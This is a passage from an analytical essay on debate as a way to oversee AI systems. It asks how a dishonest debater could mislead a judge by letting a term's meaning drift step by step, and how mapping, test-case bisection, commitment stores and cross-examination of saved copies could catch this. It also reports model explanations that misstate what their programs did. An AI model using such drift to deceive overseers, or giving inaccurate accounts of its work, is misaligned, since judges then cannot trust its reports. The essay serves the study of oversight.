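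So people can widen a concept without meaning to. A judge who hears about many logs, but never about a payment that a person approved, might likewise begin to accept weaker things as review. But in the dots experiment, people's standard shifted because different examples became common. Nobody was arguing for anything, and no conclusion depended on where the standard ended up.

In *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) studied arguments which warn that accepting one case will lead to accepting a worse one. They traced the force of these arguments to people's tendency to admit a case to a category more readily once they have admitted a similar one. The more alike the cases were, the more convincing people found the argument.

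An experiment with colours suggests the opposite. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley showed people an ordered series of shades, for example from green to blue. People called fewer shades "green" when they started at green than when they started at blue. If small steps made people drift, starting at green should have led them to call more shades "green".

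This is encouraging for a judge because it suggests that people who watch a series can become wary of the word they began with. But the participants could see each new shade, whereas the bank's listener reads the same sentence at every node.

The study of stances included a small test of human readers. Nine people, working without AI, each read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", and chose the stance that each one expressed. The individual readers agreed with the majority of the nine 74% of the time. GPT-5.4, reading the same arguments, agreed with that majority 47% of the time. (The comparison favours the people a little, because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority.)

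When GPT-5.4 had written an argument for "disagree", the people mostly read it as "disagree", while the model's reading shifted to "disagree strongly". But the people read all 20 arguments that were supposed to express "agree" as disagreement. The meaning had changed during the writing, and even a careful reader can't discover that without seeing the original instruction.

The experts who helped Becker and colleagues were in a similar position. Eight of them examined excerpts from 170 discussions in which the score had fallen, and marked what had gone wrong:

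| Problem | Discussions out of 170 |
|---|---|
| No progress, such as repetition or going in circles | 60 |
| Unhelpful, excessive or contradictory feedback | 45 |
| Lack of clarity, including trivial changes and overgeneralising | 43 |
| Ignoring the task | 35 |
| Gaps in knowledge | 28 |
| Errors of logic | 28 |
| Poor engagement with the other speakers | 25 |
| Errors of language | 23 |
| Something else | 8 |
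| None of these | 29 |

The numbers add up to more than 170 because an excerpt could have several problems. Only about one in six excerpts had errors of logic, which are what a step-by-step check looks for. In another 29 excerpts, the experts saw none of the listed problems, although the answer had scored worse than before.

To keep the reading manageable, the researchers limited each excerpt to the turn in which the score fell and the turn before it. They acknowledge that the full discussion might have held useful information. The 29 cases do not prove that the experts missed something, because a harmless change in wording can also lower the score. To tell missed problems from harmless changes, researchers would have to give other experts the whole discussion and see whether they found more.

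### Do language models notice?

A language model did worse at a related task. Becker and colleagues gave a model the answers from two consecutive turns, without the correct solution, and asked whether the discussion was drifting. On difficult multiple-choice questions, it caught 57% of the real cases and correctly passed 92% of the turns where nothing was wrong, but only 15% of the turns it flagged were real cases of drift.

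The reason is that real cases were rare. The published rates imply that about 24 in every 1,000 pairs of turns were drifting. The model would catch 14 of those and raise 78 false alarms among the rest. A judge who acted on every alarm would interrupt five or six sound discussions for each one that needed it. Becker and colleagues offer the method only as a first baseline. It used the same model as the discussion, so a stronger or specially trained checker might do better. But the method compared neighbouring turns, and the bank's argument can pass that kind of check even when the checker makes no mistakes.

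The closest test of whether models respond to a stepwise change in a term comes from programming. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and altered them one word at a time. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, defined as unbroken runs of "non-space characters". They replaced "characters" with "scalars", then "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes". A phoneme is a unit of sound and a morpheme is a unit of meaning, so by the end the problem, as worded, was about something else.

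All six models kept writing the same program, which splits the text at the spaces. One of them put "morphemes" in brackets after "characters" while explaining the task, but still solved the original problem. The models saw only one version of the problem at a time, not the series of changes, much as a judge sees only one node.

The result held for many but not all of the problems. When the edits replaced ordinary words with jargon, 56% of the programs still passed the tests for the original problem. The first replacement lowered the pass rate by 25 to 35 percentage points. After a few more, the rate settled at around 50%, even though later replacements took the text further from the original.

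Ismailov and Asanova also tried changes that nobody should ignore, such as swapping "max" for "min". After these changes, 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. This figure may overstate how often the models adapted, because they failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any changes, and a program that fails by accident looks the same as one that has adapted. Versions of the models designed for longer reasoning were no better, and with jargon they returned to the original solution slightly more often.

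The models' explanations were a poor guide to what their programs did. The explanations changed as the wording of the problem changed, but more than half of those that differed markedly from the first one came with a program that still solved the old problem. A judge who asked a model whether it had taken account of a new term therefore could not rely on a fluent answer.

This result calls for caution because the problems are well known and the models may have remembered the solutions. When the researchers hid the function's name, which often identifies the problem, the models returned to the original solution less often. Also, "an unbroken run of non-space morphemes" hardly makes sense, so a programmer might also assume that the author meant characters. Such charitable reading makes human judges vulnerable to drift, but it is not always a mistake.

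Models do sometimes notice a small change when everything they need is in front of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LGMT*, where a model was asked whether "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car". It answered yes. When they changed "car" to "vehicle" in the first sentence only, it answered that the conclusion was unknown, since a vehicle with four wheels need not be a car. This single example doesn't show how often models notice such changes. In this case, the old word and the new one were side by side, and the conclusion plainly depended on the difference.

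The same researchers found that models also change their verdicts when they shouldn't. They rewrote arguments using rules of logic that preserve meaning, such as turning "if it is a bird, it can fly" into "if it cannot fly, it is not a bird". Across 3,091 sampled sets of arguments, six models often gave inconsistent answers to logically equivalent versions. A change in a model's verdict is therefore weak evidence that a term has changed meaning.

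Together with the programming results, this makes a model an unreliable judge of drift, since it can miss a change that matters and react to one that doesn't. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues on conceptual grounds that models tend to settle on a single reading of an open term. A model that did this separately at each node could easily settle on a different reading each time.

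### What happened in human debates about stories

The most encouraging evidence about debate comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In this study, people who had read a science fiction story debated difficult questions about it before a judge who had not read it. One side defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and either could show the judge short quotations that she knew were genuine. In a second arrangement, the judge questioned a single expert who had an even chance of defending the wrong answer.

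In 154 debates, the judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had only one expert. Obfuscated arguments, which had troubled the physics debates at OpenAI, were not a significant problem. Most of the debaters were experienced members of a university debating team, so if people could easily win with long arguments whose flaws nobody can find, we might have expected some of them to do it.

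Michael and colleagues recorded what caused each wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Only 8%, or two of about 24, involved a question that depended on slight differences in meaning. This label covers fine distinctions in the question itself, so even those two may not have involved a term whose meaning shifted during the debate.

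Several features of the setting would have made gradual drift difficult. The debaters wrote freely and did not have to narrow each round to one disputed subclaim. The judge could read the whole exchange, ask either side what it meant, and continue until she was satisfied. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, three times the limit in the physics debates. The story's text was fixed, so if a debater stretched a term, the other side could quote the story in response.

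The debates were also short, averaging 2.7 rounds, and a typical session came to about 1,000 words. The stories were much longer, at about 28,000 characters, but most of the questions didn't need a long chain of reasoning in which each conclusion becomes the next premise. On average, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story before deciding.

Michael and colleagues point out that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that a stronger opponent would find. This is hard to check from the transcripts, because one would have to invent the better strategy and guess whether the judge would have fallen for it. Debates in which GPT-4 took both sides don't settle the question either. Judges were right in 78% of those debates and in 80% of sessions with a single GPT-4 expert, and the model argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges did better when it was being dishonest. To use gradual drift,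 a debater would have to plan the last sense of a term before introducing the first, which takes more skill than either the students or GPT-4 had to show.

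## How can a long argument be tested for a change of meaning?

Neither people nor language models reliably notice a gradual change of meaning as they read, so they have to check for one deliberately. The easiest test is to compare two uses of the term. Substituting a definition or mapping the argument takes more work. Searching with a test case takes only a few questions, but someone has to find the right case first.

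### Comparing the first use with the last

The checker traces the conclusion's key term back to the earliest claim that the conclusion rests on. She writes out what the term means in each place and asks whether someone who accepts the early claim has thereby accepted the conclusion. In the bank example, she could expose the fault in a minute by setting "the software records the payment in a log that staff can open" beside "a person reads and approves the payment before the money leaves".

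Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, complains of a shift in meaning that this test would catch. Some philosophers identify mathematics with formal systems, in which a machine could check every proof symbol by symbol. According to Lakatos, they first say something true about formal systems, then say it about "mathematics", which is fair if the word means only formal systems, and finally use the word in its ordinary sense. His example is W. V. Quine's remark that a mathematician finds a proof by insight and luck, but others can then check it. Lakatos replies that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and has sometimes taken decades.

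The checker has to write down what the words mean in each node, because both of the bank's nodes read "our payments are reviewed" and copying the words would show no change. She also has to follow the claim through changes of wording. If the bank had moved from "reviewed" to "checked" to "approved", a search for "reviewed" would find no late use to compare.

A term can also change meaning partway through an argument and then return to its first meaning. Suppose the bank starts with one small branch where a person approves every payment. Halfway through, it says that its other branches review their payments too, which is true if reviewing means keeping a log. It then concludes that a person approves every payment at every branch. The first and last uses have the same meaning, so to catch the change between them, the checker would also have to look at the nodes where the bank brings in new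 evidence.

### Putting one definition in place of the term

In this test, the checker writes a single definition and puts it in place of the term at every node. She then judges each node again as if the term had never been there. As before, any exact definition of "reviewed" makes the bank's argument fail at some node. The test requires a new judgment of every node, so an argument of sixty nodes needs sixty. The substitution also makes sentences longer. "A person reads and approves it before the money leaves" would use about a fifth of the 250 characters that debaters had in the physics experiments.

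The test doesn't work if the definition is vague. The bank might propose that a payment is reviewed when "a responsible person gives it appropriate attention in good time". At node 1 it can say that a log counts as appropriate attention for routine payments, and at node 7 that only approval does. The wording of the definition stays the same, but the drift is now in "appropriate" instead of "reviewed".

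Defining "appropriate" may only move the vagueness again, this time into the words of the definition. In Lakatos's dialogue *Proofs and Refutations*, the sceptical pupil Kappa argues that anyone who protects a claim with ever more rigorous definitions has to state them "in terms whose vagueness has not been exposed yet". He concludes that nobody ever escapes vagueness this way.

Kappa is probably right, but the checker doesn't have to remove all vagueness. The definition only has to settle the cases on which the conclusion depends. "Read" is also vague, since it is unclear whether a clerk who glanced at the amount has read the payment, but this doesn't matter if no disputed payment got just a glance.

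A definition can also be exact enough but still useless. If "reviewed" means "handled under the bank's review procedure", every node may be true, including the last, but the outsider still doesn't know whether a person approves anything.

### Mapping the argument

An argument map is a diagram with claims in boxes and lines showing which claims support which. Teachers of the method use two rules to find hidden premises. Austhink's tutorial *The Rabbit Rule* (2006) requires every significant term in a conclusion to appear in at least one of its premises. Austhink's *Holding Hands* (2006) adds that any term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must appear in another premise.

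Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, apply both rules to a remark about Jackson Pollock's abstract painting *Blue Poles*. Somebody says that art must represent the world to appeal to a broad audience for generations, so *Blue Poles* will not appeal to a broad audience. "Blue Poles" is in the conclusion but not in the stated premise, so the missing premise must contain it. The missing premise must also contain "represent the world", which appears only in the stated premise. The speaker has assumed that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world, and a listener can now challenge that assumption.

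If every box in the bank's map says "our payments are reviewed", the rules won't reveal a change of meaning, because they only check the wording. Austhink's *No Danglers* (2006), which combines the rules, warns that they don't guarantee a good argument. Davies and colleagues tell students to write claims that are neither vague nor ambiguous, but note that the software doesn't check what goes into the boxes. They also tell students to merge claims that make the same point, which could hide the drift, because a student who took the bank's wording at face value would merge all seven boxes into one.

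The rules become much more useful once the wording in each box makes the intended sense explicit. The step from node 5 to node 6 then reads "staff read the payment within an hour, so staff read it before the money leaves". The phrase "before the money leaves" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise. The obvious missing premise is "if staff read a payment within an hour, they read it before the money leaves", which is false because the money leaves after ten minutes.

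Austhink's *Using Rabbit* notes that the rule gives strong clues to what is missing but doesn't mechanically determine it. The bank could therefore choose a different premise, such as "staff who read payments within an hour are reading them at about the time the money leaves", and a tolerant judge might accept it. The mapping rules don't prevent this, because they apply within one step of the argument. They are a form of local checking, although stricter than reading each node and asking whether it sounds right.

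Davies and colleagues report that intensive courses in argument mapping raise critical thinking scores by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the usual gain from a critical thinking course. The figure comes from a meta-analysis by van Gelder, one of Davies's two co-authors. The scores measure reasoning in general, so the gain doesn't show that mapping helps people notice meaning drift.

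### Searching by halves with a test case

A test case is a concrete case that the checker keeps fixed while asking, at different nodes, whether the term covers it. One example is a payment that nobody ever read, although staff opened the log that week. It counts as "reviewed" at node 1, where the word means that the payment is in a log staff can open, but not at node 7, where it means that a person approved the payment in time.

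The checker now asks about the same payment at node 4, where the wording is "read within a day". The answer is no, so the verdict changed between nodes 1 and 4. The answer is yes at node 2, "in a log that staff open every week", and no at node 3, "read within a week". After three questions, the checker knows that the verdict changed between nodes 2 and 3.

There has to be a break whenever the verdicts at the two ends differ. Write *v*(*k*) = 1 if the term covers the case at node *k*, and *v*(*k*) = 0 if it doesn't. If every node gave the same verdict as the next, then

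*v*(1) = *v*(2) = … = *v*(*n*)

and a case that counts at the first node would count at the last. So if *v*(1) = 1 and *v*(*n*) = 0, some node must say yes while the next says no. This is what makes the test suitable for drift: unlike "nearly the same sense", "the same verdict on this payment" carries over along a chain.

Each question halves the stretch that can contain the break. After the two questions about the ends, an argument of *n* nodes therefore needs at most log₂(*n* − 1) more, rounded up. That is 3 more questions for 7 nodes, 6 for 60, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million.

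A different payment breaks the chain in a different place. One that a clerk read after three hours counts as reviewed up to node 4 but not at node 5, "read within an hour". One that a clerk read after thirty minutes counts at node 5 but not at node 6, because the money had already gone. It is possible to find a payment for each of the six steps:

| Payment | Senses that cover it | Break between nodes |
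|---|---|---|
| It is in the log, but staff didn't open the log that week | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Staff opened the log, but nobody read the payment | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| A clerk read it after three days | 1 to 3 | 3 and 4 |
| A clerk read it after three hours | 1 to 4 | 4 and 5 |
| A clerk read it after thirty minutes | 1 to 5 | 5 and 6 |
| A clerk read it after five minutes, but nobody approved it | 1 to 6 | 6 and 7 |

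Every step has a real fault, because at least one payment counts as "reviewed" under the meaning before the step but not under the meaning after it. Yet no single step takes "reviewed" all the way from a log to an approval. Some steps are worse than others. If nobody ever reads nine payments out of ten, those nine count as reviewed at node 2 but not at node 3. An honest debater who may dispute only one step should pick the one between those nodes.

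Researchers already use search by halves to find mistakes in mathematical solutions written by language models. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a model takes the first half of a wrong solution and tries several times to complete it. If no attempt reaches the right answer, the first mistake is very likely in that half. With eight attempts at each point tested, a solution of 64 steps needs about 48 attempts, compared with 512 if the model starts from every step in turn. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reduces the number of searches a little further by not always starting in the middle. In its analysis of 22,000 wrong solutions, the position of the first mistake depended strongly on the problem's difficulty. In its worked example, starting from a likely place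 finds the mistake in two searches instead of three. Someone who suspects a particular node of the bank's argument could start there too.

The comparison is limited because those methods require the right answer to the problem. However, a question about a test case, such as whether a payment that nobody read counts as "read within a day", is much easier to answer than whether a step is sound. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that even strong automatic checkers have difficulty detecting errors in the steps of a solution.

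The search can miss breaks. It finds only one, even if a term loses a case, regains it and loses it again. It finds none if the verdicts at the two ends agree. In the example of the honest small branch, an unread payment doesn't count at the start, counts in the middle and doesn't count at the end, so the checker would need to ask a third question, in the middle, before she could start the search.

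In a very long argument, the step where the search ends may also look trivial. If the bank shortens the delay from a week to ten minutes in sixty small steps, the payment read after three hours might fall between "within three hours and ten minutes" and "within two hours and fifty minutes". The bank can fairly reply that hardly any payments fall between those two limits. A judge who hears only about that step may let it pass, so she also needs to hear the verdicts at the two ends, which expose the fault. The search gives the debater a node to point at, which a debate with recursion requires.

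### When a debater won't answer yes or no

If a node says only "our payments are reviewed", the bank can choose how to answer. It may say at node 4 that an unread payment counts, which moves the break to a later node. It can't get rid of the break that way. If it keeps saying yes all the way to node 7, it admits that its conclusion doesn't require anyone to approve a payment. (It could still give different answers to the same question at different times, which is the kind of evasion that cross-examination is meant to prevent.)

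An answer in the bank can also be "borderline". Suppose a clerk scrolled past a payment in the log five minutes after the order, and the question is whether she read it. The bank's answer is yes at nodes 1 and 2, borderline at nodes 3 to 6, and no at node 7, so no neighbouring pair goes straight from yes to no.

The checker can then ask whether the term *clearly* covers the payment, and treat "borderline" as a no. This question again has only two answers, so the argument for a break still works, and the search shows that clear coverage stops after node 2. Losing clear coverage is enough to damage the bank's argument, because the bank uses each node to support the next.

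"Clearly" is vague too, so a stubborn debater could dispute that word as well. Changing the case is usually simpler. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, two pupils argue about whether a five-pointed star is a polygon. The teacher sets the dispute aside and asks for an example that meets both definitions, which another pupil provides. The checker could likewise replace the payment that a clerk scrolled past with one that never appeared on anyone's screen. If a debater calls every proposed case borderline, he is in effect saying that his term has no clear cases at that node, and then the term can't support a conclusion about all payments.

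### Who finds the case?

A test case reveals a change of meaning if the term covers it at the first node but not at the last. In the bank example, such a case is a payment for which the opening evidence is true and the conclusion is false, which makes it a counterexample to the whole argument.

The judge can sometimes find a case that fits one sense of a word but not the other by drawing cases at random. If nine payments in ten went unread, one draw will probably be enough. If only one in a hundred left the bank without approval, she would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. Outside a bank, there may be no list of cases to draw from. A judge who knows no chemistry can't come up with examples of "stable" compounds, let alone say which ones fit only one of the word's two senses.

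The honest debater is the natural choice to find a test case, because it knows the subject and has a reason to look. The judge then only has to assess that case at the start and end of the argument, which is often much easier than finding it. The same division of labour makes debate attractive in general.

The test case can come from outside the subject of the debate, because it tests the term. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a new cipher is "secure", starting from the fact that nobody has broken it and concluding that nobody can. The honest debater can't break the new cipher, but he can point to an older one that went unbroken for years until somebody broke it. During those years, the older cipher was "secure" in the sense that nobody had broken it, but not in the sense that nobody could.

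This works less well for words such as "fair" or "good", because the two sides may disagree about the verdict at both the start and the end of the argument, and the judge may have no independent way to settle it. It also works badly when neither debater knows the cases that matter. So if nobody finds a case that reveals a change of meaning, that is some evidence against drift, but how much depends on who looked and how well they know the subject.

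### Honest reasoning changes its terms too

If a checker treated every change of meaning as a fault, she would throw out a good deal of sound reasoning. Lakatos's dialogue is about one such history. For a cube, with 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2

The class conjectures that this holds for every polyhedron (roughly, a solid with flat faces). The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. The next steps are to draw diagonals until the flat network consists of triangles, then remove the triangles one at a time until one is left. Cutting out the face lowers *V* − *E* + *F* by 1, and the later steps don't change it. For the last triangle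 it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so for the polyhedron it is 2.

Other pupils then produce shapes that break the formula. Each time, a pupil called Delta replies that the shape isn't a polyhedron at all:

| Shape | *V* − *E* + *F* | Delta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it | 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so these are two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge or at a corner | 3 | Exactly two polygons must meet at each edge, and there must be a way from any polygon to any other that doesn't go through a corner |
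| A solid with twelve star-shaped faces | −6 | The edges of a polygon may meet only at its corners |
| A picture frame | 0 | Through any point, at least one plane must cut the solid in a single polygon |
| A cylinder | 1 | An edge must have two ends |

This looks a lot like the bank example. A pupil called Alpha accuses Delta of "weird shifts of meaning" and sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds, since nobody could then refute the formula. Alpha storms out of the classroom before the cylinder comes up.

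Later in the dialogue, another pupil, Pi, defends Delta. Pi argues that the people who first stated the formula were thinking of solids such as cubes, prisms and pyramids, and that Delta has stuck to that class and changed only the wording of his definition. In Pi's view, Delta's critics stretched the word by reading the old definition to include shapes that nobody had meant. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the real history was less tidy than Pi makes it, since Kepler had described star-shaped solids long before.

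Test cases reveal a change of meaning better than a comparison of wording does, because a definition can be reworded without changing its sense. If Pi is right, someone who compared only the wording of Delta's first and last definitions would have blamed the wrong person. A cube and a pyramid count as polyhedra under all of Delta's definitions, and the picture frame didn't count for the people who first used the word. The sense can also change while the wording stays the same, as the bank example shows.

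But Lakatos doesn't think the critics did any harm. Their odd shapes forced mathematicians to see that the proof needs a surface that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. With this condition identified, the theorem applies to things that nobody would once have called polyhedra, such as Pi's example of a globe with a political map on it, as long as no country or sea forms a ring. Pi would rather drop the word "polyhedron" at this point, since it "no longer denotes what it set out to denote".

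Lakatos even says that useful stretching has to start out too slight to notice, because people might otherwise refuse to accept it as criticism. This makes useful stretching uncomfortably similar to meaning drift.

Rudolf Carnap described a more open way of changing a concept, which he called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the task is to transform "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful, and as simple as those demands allow. Because the new concept only has to be similar to the old one, an explication may well change some verdicts on test cases. A bank that announces "from now on, *reviewed* means that a named person approved the payment before the money left" is changing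 a concept in much this way, and isn't being dishonest.

Carnap and Lakatos disagree about when concepts should be clarified. Lakatos objects to making this a preliminary to scientific discussion. He points out that mathematicians who studied polyhedra with tunnels got a better concept by trying to prove and refute a conjecture about such shapes, not by analysing the vague word "tunnel". If he is right, a rule requiring debaters to give every definition at the start would sometimes be impossible to follow.

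### A rule for permitted change

A two-part rule would allow honest changes of meaning. Anyone who changes the sense of a term would have to say so, preferably with an example where the old and new senses differ. They would then have to prove again, in the new sense, every earlier step that used the old sense and that the conclusion still depends on.

The teacher in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* comes close to following this rule. His proof at first lets him remove the triangles in any order. A pupil shows that removing one from the middle of the network spoils the count, so the teacher restricts himself to triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which removing a boundary triangle splits the network in two and spoils the count again. The teacher could say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal doesn't split the network, but he says that honesty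 forbids him to make hidden changes with sentences that begin "I meant". He openly replaces the claim with a new one, that the triangles can be removed in some suitable order. He hasn't yet proved this new claim, and Kappa immediately asks how he knows that such an order exists.

The rule also shows whether the formula carries over to a new use of the word "polyhedron". If somebody extends the word to the globe with its map, the proof can be run again from the beginning and it succeeds, so the formula carries over. If somebody extends it to the picture frame, the formula doesn't carry over, because the proof fails at the first step, where a frame with one face missing can't be stretched flat.

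The bank's argument fails the second part of the rule. Once "reviewed" means that a person approved the payment in time, the bank has to go back to node 1 and show that a person approves the payments recorded in the log, and it has no evidence of that. Splitting the change into smaller pieces doesn't help. If the bank re-proves its earlier nodes after each of the six shifts, it has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 nodes to prove again. It can save work by re-proving them once, in the final sense of the term, but that amounts to replacing the term with one definition throughout.

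An honest debater usually has much less to do. Rewording that changes no verdicts isn't a change of sense, so it needs no new proof. A claim that all payments are reviewed can also move from a stricter sense of "reviewed" to a looser one without new proof, because the looser sense covers every payment that the stricter one does. If a bank had shown that a person approves every payment before the money leaves, it could then say that staff read every payment within a day. The bank's actual argument goes from the looser sense to the stricter one, so it does need new proof. For a claim that something is *not* reviewed, the safe direction is the reverse.

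Critics need to follow the rule too, or they could seem to refute any argument by stretching its terms. Kappa shows how by "refuting" two plus two equals four. He orders two articles that weigh two pounds each, they arrive in a box that weighs one pound, and he concludes that two and two make five. He has switched from addition to packing without saying so. Under the rule, he would have to announce that change and show that the original claim was about packing, but it was about addition. The honest debater who brings up an unread payment can follow the rule, because an unread payment is a payment in the ordinary sense and the bank's conclusion was about all payments.

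If Lakatos is right that people accept some fruitful stretching of concepts only because they don't notice it, announcing every change might have slowed the theory of polyhedra down. This drawback matters more in research, where the aim is to find better concepts, than in a debate about whether money leaves a bank without approval. A debater who drifts on purpose won't announce the change, so the judge still needs a test to find it before she can use the rule to decide what to demand.

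## Can a debate protocol hold a debater to one meaning?

A judge can demand a new proof after a change of meaning only if she can show what the debater meant before. Philosophers who write rules for arguments have long relied on a public record of what each side has accepted. AI debate also makes it possible to question a saved copy of a debater, which human debate can't do.

### A record of what each side has accepted

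In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each party to a dialogue a commitment store, a public record of the statements the party has accepted and can be held to. A statement enters the store when the party asserts it, or when the other side asserts it and the party doesn't object. The store doesn't have to match what the party believes.

Parties also need a way to take statements back, but it has to be limited, because nobody would be held to the record if they could retract anything freely. Without any way to retract, an honest person would be stuck with every mistake. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe address this problem in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe and van Laar return to it in *Exploring Dialogue* (2026).

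A store of sentences doesn't prevent meaning drift and may even make it easier. The bank uses the same sentence, "our payments are reviewed", at all seven nodes, so its store holds one entry and doesn't record the six shifts in meaning. If an outsider accepts the sentence at node 1, where it is true, the same entry goes into her own store, and at node 7 the bank can remind her that she has already agreed.

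*The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) deals with someone in her position, who has committed herself to a statement and then finds it ambiguous. Its example is the word "obligatory", which can mean morally or legally obligatory. If her opponent's two reasons use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. If they use it in the same sense, the conclusion follows, but she doesn't accept both reasons. She should therefore be free to say which sense she agreed to. The traditional Latin reply is *distinguo*, "I distinguish". In *Distinguo*, Mackenzie (1988) proposed a formal dialogue with a device for criticising an equivocal argument. The outsider could tell the bank that she had agreed to a log, not an approval.

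According to Macagno, Hamblin regarded equivocation as a point of order, to be settled by the rules of the dialogue and not by arguing about its subject. On this view, the outsider could ask which sense the bank was using without first proving anything about payments.

She does need a distinction that others will accept. According to an entry on the website of the French research organisation CNRS, a *distinguo* is justified when it rests on a distinction that people already recognise, such as one in a dictionary. "Metal", for instance, can mean a chemical element or an alloy. The difference between a log and an approval would probably pass this test, but no dictionary separates "read within a day" from "read within an hour" as two senses of "reviewed". The reply therefore works when she compares the start and end of the bank's argument, but not against any single step in the middle.

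Ambiguity can derail a discussion even when both parties act in good faith. A Dutch police officer and a man called W.B. once disagreed about whether W.B. had driven a car. The Dutch verb, *besturen*, comes from the word for steering, and W.B. had driven in the officer's sense of the word but not in his own. van Laar's (2003) doctoral thesis, *The Dialectic of Ambiguity*, is about ambiguity in argument. *Ambiguity in argument* proposes that the rules of a dialogue should tolerate ambiguous words, partly because nobody can always tell in advance which words will cause trouble. Either party may criticise an ambiguity or correct one of its own. To discourage nitpicking and needless precision, the parties may also question whether a criticism or correction was appropriate.

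That last rule would help the bank. If the bank spread its argument over sixty tiny shifts in meaning, an objection to any one of them would look like nitpicking. A critic would do better to object once, to the difference between the first sense and the last. The bank could also present each shift as a clarification, and *The dialectic of ambiguity* lists definitions and clarifications among the moves that still need their own models.

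A store could record the sense of a word in each sentence by including verdicts on a few test cases, such as whether "reviewed" covers a payment that nobody read. But a debater who knows which node is under attack can choose the verdict that helps him at that node.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination is meant to take away that choice. As Barnes and Christiano describe it, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. The opponent can quote its answers to the judge, who doesn't have to follow the rest of the questioning.

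The OpenAI researchers illustrated this with a debate about primes. It starts from the false claim that there are nine primes up to 20, then narrows to the dishonest debater's claim that there are five up to 10. He supports this by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition, the only prime in the range is 7, so the honest debater disputes the second subclaim and quotes the definition in the next round.

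If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would instead have disputed the step from the two subclaims to the total, because that step would have counted 5 twice.

In the debate itself, the dishonest debater would wait to see which of these objections he faced and choose his definition accordingly, but the copy can't do this. If it picks a definition at random, other copies will sometimes pick the other one. With even odds, ten copies would all agree only once in 512 attempts on average. When they disagree, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers. If the copy refuses to say whether a claim is true, the honest debater can quote the refusal when the dishonest one later tries to rely on the claim.

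The same method works for the counter that adds 10 in each half of a stretch. The dishonest debater described its states as "between 20 and 24", "in the thirties" and "between 45 and 49". Suppose a copy has to give exact numbers and answers 22, 32 and 47. The first half is correct, but the second is wrong because 32 plus 10 is 42. Other numbers might move the mistake to the first half, but they can't remove it, because the last state is always at least 21 more than the first and the counter adds only 20.

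### What the theory assumes

The OpenAI researchers calculated that cross-examination raises the class of questions a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. A question is in NEXP if a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. Such a proof is too long to write out in a debate, but a copy of a debater that always starts from the same saved state resembles a table with an answer to every possible question, and the table can contain the whole proof. To expose a false proof, the honest debater only has to show the judge a few entries that contradict each other.

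This result assumes that the copies can't communicate and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the honest debater knows everything the dishonest one knows, including how each copy would answer. The researchers thought this reasonable because both debaters are copies of one system. A reader objected that if he and a copy of himself each had a puzzle to solve, each would work on his own and know little about the other's. One reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations, making them in effect one model consulted twice. Its author admitted being fairly uncertain about such details.

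Most of the gain disappears if the debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that one can then trust essentially only the conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. In the theory, this reduces the class of problems that debate can solve to MA, in which one party writes a proof of manageable length and the judge checks it using random numbers. MA lies inside PSPACE, the class in the original theory.

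This matters less for the bank, whose sixty nodes would fit on a few pages. Cross-examination there only has to stop a debater from changing his meaning to suit the objection.

### Objections to cross-examination

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI researchers looked for rules that would give human debaters similar incentives. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may go back to the relevant round, hold the opponent to a definition and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

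In another version, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room and later answers from notes. The questioner's teammate then sees two definitions and must guess which came from the person who missed the debate. Readers noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team should demand this test as soon as its chance of winning falls below 50%. One reader suggested asking the debater and the absent teammate the same yes-or-no question and letting the questioner win if their answers differed. He acknowledged that an honest pair might well disagree if the question were obscure enough, such as a sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

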